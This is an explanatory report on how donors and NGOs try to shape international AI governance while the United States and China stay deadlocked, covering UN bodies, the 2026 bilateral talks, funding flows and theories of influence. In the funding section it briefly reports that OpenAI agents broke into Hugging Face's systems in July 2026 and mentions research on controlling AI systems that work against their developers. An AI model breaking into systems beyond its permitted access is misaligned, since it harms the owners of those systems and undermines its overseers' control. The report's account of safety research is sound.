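# Philanthropists and NGOs in international AI governance when the great powers are deadlocked

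## Over what are the great powers deadlocked on AI, and which private actors are involved?

International AI governance is the effort by states to manage artificial intelligence together, through shared institutions, rules and habits of consultation. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these systems, while people in every country use them and live with the consequences. The two countries, the great powers of the field, talk to each other but are deadlocked over limits. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed to any binding international limit on what anyone may build or do with AI, and neither has accepted an outside constraint that it could not drop at will.

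Private actors have moved into this gap. Some are donors, people or foundations that give money for a public purpose. Others are non-governmental organisations (NGOs), non-profit bodies that campaign, do research or bring rival experts together. None of them can sign a treaty or demand entry to a data centre, but they can try to influence the governments that can. A few also want to found global institutions themselves.

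### What exists so far

States could cooperate on AI in several ways, some much harder than others. The easiest is shared science, a common account of what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. States could also agree on standards for testing systems or reporting on them, or on limits that forbid or restrict some kinds of development or use. Verification would let each state check that the others were keeping to the limits, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material.

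Shared science has advanced furthest. The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in 2025, with 40 members from all five UN regions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, presented in July 2026. According to the report, the United States has roughly 75 per cent, and China 15 per cent, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence for it is clear. Yet its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy, arguing that this would politicise the evidence.

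The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all 193 UN member states that the General Assembly created alongside it. The forum hosts discussions but has no power to make rules. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and companies, academics and NGOs attended. A second session follows in New York in May 2027, and the forum has no mandate beyond that. Some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted after the Geneva session saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract, with no clear next steps.

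Standards are voluntary and scattered. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, companies voluntarily report on how they manage risk. The process was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders left it out of their summit texts a month later. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and China both signed the non-binding Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, which was also non-binding, but the United States refused.

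One treaty on AI exists, the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how powerful an AI system may be, and it does not cover national defence. The United States signed it in 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified it, so it is not a party. China took no part in the negotiations. There is no international arrangement for checking AI development.

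### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States objects to central control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in September 2026 that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and that the United States had asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. President Trump gave a more practical reason that month, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. The United States took part in the Geneva session only at working level, and its speaker focused on adoption, economic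 growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

The United States will still join international AI arrangements that widen the market for American technology, but not ones that give an international body a say over what American companies build. The State Department runs Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories after the coalition's June 2026 summit. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth.

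China states its position in nearly opposite terms. Asked in September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented them as one path among several. He said China wants the UN to be the "main channel" and the resulting system to be fair and equitable, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi Jinping pressed for safeguards at the White House that month, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

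Beijing is also building a new institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. Its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, so its stated purpose is more to widen access to AI than to restrain it. Tanner and colleagues see it as a sign that Beijing wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance. That would be hard to reconcile with treating the UN as the "main channel", but twenty-nine signatories are too few to show which of the two Beijing will favor.

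### Why the stalemate persists

Chatham House, a London think tank, says cooperation is "near impossible" because of rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions, and the imbalance between governments and the companies they would regulate.

The geopolitical argument starts from each government's incentives. The United States hosts the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so on this view it gains nothing by constraining them through a treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. Both governments also believe that the first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might win an advantage that nobody could match.

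The United States could gain from a limit that binds both sides, because a domestic law does nothing about Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks. The harder obstacle is trusting the other side to comply. Inspections that reach inside the models could require China to hand over weights, but counting the chips in a data centre would not.

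International institutions are weak. The UN cannot override a sovereign state, lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up with AI, and is cutting its spending. Because it works by consensus, its texts tend to include only what the least willing member will accept. The European Union passed the most ambitious AI law, but few others have copied it, and the EU has since softened its approach.

To show the imbalance between regulators and AI companies, Chatham House compares an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU allotted to enforcing and implementing its AI Act. Regulators mostly cannot test a frontier model independently, so they rely on what developers choose to tell them. A determined government can still force a company to act. In June 2026 the US government chose to do so without other governments,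 when its Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading American developer, withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Chatham House identifies the decline of shared facts as another barrier. States that disagree about what counts as evidence of danger will also disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule. The UN Panel is an attempt to restore shared facts, which may be why its chairs guard its neutrality so closely.

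### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI, so Chatham House's claim that competition has brought discussion of global AI governance to a standstill is no longer accurate for them. In September 2026 their officials held the first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Their diplomats had met once before on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days of the September dialogue, but the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis*.

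A day later, the two sides announced that they would hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described an understanding to jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

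The two governments even named the subject differently. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese announcement kept to "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, including the systems already on sale, so the title does not limit the talks to hypothetical machines. A more serious gap is that the White House did not define an incident, because a channel of this kind is useful only if each side knows when to call.

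In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the November leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that made no progress on the dispute over chip exports.

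The only reported result on AI concerned military use. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview, in which he also gave a narrower version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

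The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions a result on testing models before release. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

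The autumn produced a dialogue, an incident channel and an oral understanding about military decisions, but no binding limit. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The private actors

Private organisations that work on this problem differ most usefully by what they do, though many do several things at once.

Funders pay for the work of the other private actors. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a prominent funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Think tanks supply analysis and draft proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit where Kelly, Mishra and Murphy work, studies how AI might come to be used in commanding nuclear weapons and how rivals could keep communicating in a crisis.

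Campaign groups try to change what the public and politicians demand. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Human rights organisations took up AI through their earlier work on war, policing and discrimination. Human Rights Watch, for instance, helped found the international campaign against weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

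Convenors host talks and invite the participants. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, runs the Forum for Cooperation on AI with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. The forum met on 23 July 2026 to review the summer's summits, under a rule that lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so officials can suggest an idea without committing a government to it.

Companies are private actors too, and they have far better access to governments than the donors and NGOs competing for the same attention. In June, France invited the heads of several AI firms to lunch with the G7 leaders. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission of about 44 members with the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic sit on it alongside heads of state.

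### What the deadlock opens and what it closes

The 2026 agreements are thin and leave much of the work undone. Someone still has to propose what counts as an AI incident, who answers the telephone and what the caller should disclose. Outside experts can propose these terms at much less risk than officials, whose proposals can appear to be government concessions. The UN bodies leave similar openings. The UN panel does not recommend policy, which leaves that task to others, and the UN forum is short of technical staff, so it has reason to listen to people who bring their own. Middle powers such as Canada, France, India and Brazil, which have diplomatic weight without being great powers, may also want a voice that talks between Washington and Beijing do not give them.

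However, Chatham House finds that middle powers have become less keen on tough governance because they worry about losing access to frontier technology. In the consultations before the Geneva session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. An NGO that proposes limits is therefore asking many governments for something other than their main priority.

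The deeper constraint is that governments and companies have to consent. If the UN Panel's figures are right, a treaty without the United States and China would not cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Private funders cannot make either country sign, and they cannot open a company's models to inspectors if the company and its government refuse. Kratsios's objection to a global authority would also apply whoever proposed it, and a billionaire's sponsorship would do little to make the idea look less "globalist".

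Chatham House suspects that a durable governance system may come only in response to a crisis, once inaction is plainly worse than coordination. If so, much of what donors and NGOs do now is preparation. They can have definitions, draft texts and working relationships ready for governments that do not yet want them, but they cannot know whether the crisis will be the kind they prepared for.

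## Who pays for work on international AI governance, and how much?

Private money for AI governance comes mainly from a few technology fortunes and a group of older American foundations. The totals these donors publish for AI combine governance with technical research, education and much else, and none separates out international work. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend heavily on what one counts.

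### An early count

In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) used the Foundation Directory, a database of grants, to estimate that private foundations in the United States gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023. They classified roughly a third of the money as going to governance and policy, and the rest to subjects such as medicine, climate change, education, fairness and the prevention of catastrophe.

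They call the total a rough minimum. The true figure is probably higher, because the directory has gaps, foundations report late, and the count leaves out companies' own giving. The one-third share is less certain and could be too high or too low, because many grants fit more than one category. For example, a grant to a think tank that drafts treaties against an AI catastrophe could count as governance or as safety.

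Over six years, $300 million averages $50 million a year, of which about $17 million went to governance and policy. The $17 million includes funding for work on American domestic law, so international work received only part of it.

Current sums are far larger. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is seven times the yearly average that Harris and Deb found for all US private foundations together. The comparison is loose, because Coefficient's figure is mostly for things other than governance and some of the apparent growth may be older money that the directory missed.

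### Donors who fear a catastrophe

Two networks of donors fund most of the work, and they have often disagreed. One focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. The other network focuses on people's rights and on harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance.

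Coefficient Giving is the largest funder concerned with catastrophic risk. It has directed about $7 billion across all its causes since 2014, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, more than double the year before.

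Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). They are commitments rather than yearly spending, so a three-year grant can count in full in its first year. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive its latest $68 million over three years.

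Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. At least another $70 million will go to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. Redwood's chief scientist was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. According to TNW, Berger told the news site Semafor that philanthropy can build such guardrails faster than government can, and said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

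The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group that also makes grants, owes its wealth to a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. He gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency created as a joke. He expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million by selling it, because few buyers were trading the coin, but it raised about $500 million. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, Buterin now objects that the institute has moved from a technical programme to political campaigning.

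The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, according to its *Financial Statements*. It held less than $6 million in assets at the end of the year. Nearly all its income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. All other contributors together gave less than $37,000. Given the size of the sums, Lightcone's money probably came from Buterin's gift, but the accounts do not show its original source.

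Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also ties some of his giving to cryptocurrency. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge, and he set the minimum for 2024 at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency, which came to $42 million. His donations paid for $51 million in grants that year, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

Much of Tallinn's money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and has a changing group of assessors recommend grants to donors. Its 2025 round came to $34.9 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 recipients, puts AI's share of the funding at 86 per cent. The main 2026 round reached $63.6 million, more than twice the top of the fund's forecast, with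 Moskovitz now contributing alongside Tallinn.

Tallinn is more interested in restricting AI than most large donors are. His stated priorities include certificates for data centres, speed limits on development, and off-switches. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize, described by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for starting inspections in which leading AI companies would check one another's security before deploying a model. The same round funded two companies that build hardware or software for verification. A treaty would need these tools, so a count of governance funding that leaves out every engineering grant would miss some of the most useful preparation for it.

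### Donors who start from present harms

The older foundations have a wider set of concerns. In October 2025, ten of them pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. Its co-chairs are the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society*, 2025). The Ford and Mozilla foundations are also members.

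The pledge averages $100 million a year. Each foundation gives most of its share through its own grants in support of the shared aims, and a smaller pooled fund makes joint grants. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, announced $10 million of its own in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The shared priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples of security, so the term here has little to do with rival states.

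Humanity AI, a pooled fund, made its first grants in May 2026, awarding $8 million to twelve organisations and setting aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Most recipients got $500,000. The AI Now Institute will study how to hold companies and governments accountable for AI's effects on labour and the climate. The Center for Democracy and Technology will lobby on civil liberties, and the Pulitzer Center will train journalists around the world to report on AI. The largest award, $3 million, supports meetings in American libraries about who should direct the technology. A grant to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, comes closest to diplomacy, but none of the twelve grants has an international agreement as its stated purpose.

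The two traditions overlap slightly. Tallinn's recent grants include $142,000 for the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, which defends civic freedoms. Harris and Deb argue that dealing with AI's present harms is in many ways a precondition for dealing with its later risks. Deb had a stake in that argument, having led Omidyar Network's work on responsible technology at the time. The argument still has some merit, since a regulator that cannot check a lending algorithm is unlikely to be able to check a frontier model. But catastrophic-risk donors still pay for tests, forecasts and research on systems that may not exist yet, while rights donors pay for people to contest the systems in use.

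### Paying for AI and paying to govern it

The largest announced sums often pay for the use of AI rather than its governance. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farms (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). A week later the foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve how AI handles languages it now serves badly. That work would help a health worker whose chatbot mistranslates a pregnant woman's symptoms, but it would not limit what a company or a state may build. Adding the $1 billion to the other totals would overstate governance funding several times over.

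Donors could attach oversight to this kind of spending at modest cost. A grant condition is one of the few rules a foundation can impose without asking any government. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia. They found fewer than twenty in ten years, and report that no major funder of AI in these regions makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would gain if funders required them.

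The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, endowed by the founder of a technology publishing company, is also a borderline case. In September 2026 it gave New York University's Center on International Cooperation $250,000 for guidance on using AI in courts and other parts of the justice system. The center will write the guidance over six months with an alliance of 19 countries and 24 organisations. Three governments will then adapt it, according to the center's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center*. This is international governance work, but it concerns how states use AI themselves.

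### What an international grant looks like

Grants for cross-border work are mostly small. In the table, the figure for the grant to the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, comes from Open Philanthropy, and the figure for the largest award comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The other figures come from the fund that Tallinn and Moskovitz now share and from the New York center's announcement. "Up to" marks awards where the fund lists a second amount separately from the main grant.

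| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Coefficient Giving | $11.5 million over two years | AI policy and standards, including international governance |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Moskovitz and Tallinn | Up to $1.6 million | Research on China and technology policy |
| PauseAI Global | Tallinn and Moskovitz | $1.5 million | Campaign for a treaty to halt frontier training |
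| The Future Society | Moskovitz and Tallinn | Up to $469,000 | AI governance research and advice |
| CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 | Cooperation on global-scale risks |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Tallinn | Up to $281,000 | Work with the UN and other international bodies |
| NYU Center on International Cooperation | McGovern Foundation | $250,000 | AI in justice systems |

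The grant to Resolution is more than 500 times the size of CIGI's award, partly because laboratory research costs more. Laboratories need computing power and have to compete with AI companies for staff, while a small institute can draft a treaty clause with a few salaries and some plane tickets. A low total for diplomacy therefore does not prove that donors have neglected it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round suggests that international work is not a top priority for funders. Four of the recipients in the table (the Oxford lab, PauseAI Global, The Future Society and the Simon Institute) together got at most $3.8 million, about 6 per cent of the round. Other groups in the round also do some international work, so the real share is higher, but it would be large only under a generous definition of such work.

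The field has changed a lot since the years Harris and Deb counted. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the exception in the table, receives about $5.8 million a year, a third of what their count implies all US private foundations together gave to AI governance in an average year.

### How much rests on one fortune

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists the main donors to AI safety with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. The 2025 figures add up to roughly $550 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient ($400 million). Coefficient's own figure for the year is $351 million, probably because it leaves out grants from two Coefficient funds that the digest includes. The next largest donor was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million.

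The rows for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient's share drops to a little over half. The expected total includes $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. These figures are guesses. The Longview figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the total counts some money twice because one funder gives through another.

Grants from seemingly separate funders can also come largely from the same donor. If an organisation wins support from both Coefficient and the 2026 round of Tallinn's fund, Moskovitz may be paying most of both grants. For example, $1.25 million of the Oxford lab's award in that round came from Moskovitz. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds about AI, few others could replace them quickly.

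Humanity AI is the obvious alternative, with $100 million a year and decisions spread across ten foundations, but it mostly backs different organisations. Its first list of grants would give a group working on US-China agreements about frontier AI little encouragement to apply.

### The money that may be coming

Far larger sums could come from the owners of the AI companies. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives the most widely used estimate, $37 billion a year. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls it "napkin math", and the steps are simple enough to check.

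The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, has a stake worth about $220 billion at a company valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they hold 13 per cent of a company worth $900 billion, the pledge is worth about $90 billion. Ransohoff estimates another $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, many of whom have promised shares to charity under a scheme in which the company matches their gifts. An earlier estimate for the employees was $20 billion to $40 billion, when the company was worth $350 billion. The three pools total $370 billion, and spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion.

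Ransohoff's upper estimate of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15 per cent a year. For comparison, Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity in total, and the $37 billion is roughly four times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, examined the estimate in a public discussion in July 2026 (Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*). Berger found the size of the pools plausible and a 10 per cent rate "not a crazy assumption", but stressed that both depend on two volatile companies. He is not neutral, since Coefficient hopes to advise some of these donors, though he expected well under half of the money to follow its lead.

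Reich thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Rich people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich was especially wary of donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts still stay untouched for decades. Giving could also exceed the estimate, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend before then.

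The OpenAI Foundation, the largest pool of money, has so far paid out slowly. It plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI. The rate may climb, since the foundation is still hiring, but it would have to rise more than twentyfold to match the rate Ransohoff assumes.

Most of the money will not go to governance either. The OpenAI Foundation's main areas are life sciences, AI's economic effects, support for communities, and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme, which deals with "new challenges that inevitably arise from more capable AI" (Associated Press, 2026). These include biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. The list does not include international agreements, and a foundation whose wealth comes from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in funding work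 to limit the company.

The new money would also tie the field's income to the AI industry's share prices. TNW points out that a fall in those prices would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny of AI, whether or not the systems had become safer. Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune gives today's groups some protection from such a fall, but they would lose it if they expanded by relying on pledges of Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

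## How can a private organisation change what states do?

For a grant to change what a government does, an official has to hear of a proposal, find it useful and defend it to colleagues and other states. Donors and NGOs can help with each step. They can also try to make it awkward for the official to do nothing.

### The methods

Governments deal with only a few of the problems that people bring to them, so much of an organisation's work is getting a problem noticed. It collects evidence, gives the problem a short name and finds people whom ministers respect to vouch for it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American NGO, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies signed it. Sixteen months later, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory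 Body on AI, cited the statement in a footnote where it mentioned people who fear extinction. But the report concentrated on near-term risks, and none of its recommendations dealt specifically with extinction.

Once a problem is on the agenda, someone has to draft a response. A small country's mission to the UN may have one diplomat covering all of technology, who will often welcome a ready-made text. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) offered one six months before the Geneva session. Camelli and de Mooij work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and Norway paid for the paper. Its "roadmap" has six annexes, including a shared framework for testing frontier models and minimum standards for governments' own use of AI. A diplomat could use one annex without the others. But the annexes are meant for governments to negotiate,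 and Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum.

Donors can also pay for the meetings. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel and Global Dialogue no new budget when it set them up. Instead, in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel, and asked that these contributions be public. Foundations that pay for travel affect who can speak at the meetings, even though they don't write the speeches.

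A slower method is to train people and place them in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit that Coefficient Giving has supported, places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of their work is domestic, but a fellow who stays in government may later help write the American position for an international meeting, and will probably remember which outside experts were useful.

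Groups without a sympathetic official can apply pressure from outside. In June 2025, with the talks on the UN Panel nearly over, Global Partners Digital, a London NGO that works on human rights online, urged everyone with an interest to lobby governments. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), it asked states to restore a role for outsiders in choosing the panel's members, but they did not. This kind of pressure depends on officials fearing some consequence, and few voters knew about the talks.

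### What happens when the great powers refuse

Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how such efforts can add up to a change in state behaviour. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the first in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm, in their sense, is a shared standard of proper conduct, and it spreads in three stages:

1. **Emergence.** Norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who work to persuade states to accept a new standard, win governments over one at a time.
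2. **Cascade.** After a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have joined, others follow quickly. They do so largely for the sake of their reputation, often without much pressure at home.
3. **Internalisation.** The standard becomes law, professional training and habit, and officials stop debating it.

A third of the UN's members is about 65 states. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For AI, which states are critical depends on the norm. Every government runs its own courts, so a standard for using AI in them could spread without the United States or China. A limit on training frontier models would need both countries, because nearly all the companies it was meant to restrain are American or Chinese. On this account, if a great power refuses such a limit, the norm stays in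 the first stage or spreads only among states with little to give up. Campaigners reply that a treaty can shame even the states that reject it, an argument that rests mainly on the history of weapons treaties.

The second account, from Margaret Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), starts with a group whose own government will not listen. The group sends its evidence to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international organisation to press the first government. Keck and Sikkink call this the "boomerang". It works best when the government under pressure needs something from the states applying it, such as aid or trade, or cares about their good opinion.

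The United States and China are poor targets on both counts. In AI, other countries mostly depend on them, and middle powers worry about losing access to frontier models. The boomerang account therefore predicts little direct effect on either government. Companies are more exposed to foreign pressure. An American group that gets nowhere in Congress could persuade regulators in a large foreign market to require safety tests, and American developers would then have to comply or stop selling there. Chinese groups have less chance to start this process because the state tightly restricts independent campaigning.

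Keck and Sikkink also distinguish several kinds of success: getting an issue discussed, changing what governments say, changing a procedure, changing a policy, and changing what states do. NGOs that report "impact" often mean one of the earlier kinds.

### Four tests of influence

An NGO that depends on grants has a reason to claim credit for a government's decision. Officials have reasons to deny it that credit, or to credit everyone who attended out of politeness. Four checks help establish whether the NGO influenced the decision.

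Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check. A proposal cannot have shaped a decision if it arrived after officials had settled their position. Comparing the proposed text with the adopted one is more informative, especially if the two share an unusual phrase or design. A shared idea proves little if everybody was discussing it. Officials who negotiated the text can describe conversations that were never written down, and their testimony is most convincing when they gain nothing by giving it.

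The hardest check on a claim of influence is whether governments would probably have made the same choice anyway. This requires looking for others who wanted the same thing and for governments' own reasons to choose it. A claim supported by timing, text and testimony can still fail this check if a powerful state was already asking for the same clause.

### Who paid for the UN's advisory body, and who fed it

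The creation of the UN Panel and Global Dialogue is a good case for these tests because the UN published many of the drafts and submissions. The process began in October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened the advisory body whose report cited the extinction statement. The body's task was to propose ways of governing AI internationally. It had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

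The body ran on donations of money and help in kind. The donors listed in its report are eleven governments, the European Union, the international organisation of French-speaking countries and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on the list. The list gives no amounts, so Omidyar's share could have been large or trivial.

Two other donors were members: Jaan Tallinn and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The technology companies were at least as well placed, with James Manyika of Google as one of the two chairs and executives from Microsoft and OpenAI as members. All of them served in a personal capacity, so they could not speak for their employers, but they still brought their employers' knowledge and contacts.

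Outsiders sent more than 250 written submissions, and over 500 experts joined 18 sessions on particular subjects. With so many contributors, it is difficult to trace any recommendation to one of them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an NGO in Washington, sent the body a five-point plan that included an international panel to monitor AI's effects on society. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that this plan "informed the report's recommendations". They all work for the center, so this is the center's own account of its influence.

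The body recommended a panel, but it very likely would have done so without the center's plan. Canada and France had announced plans for an international panel on AI in 2018, and the body modelled its version partly on the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions of various kinds by 2023.

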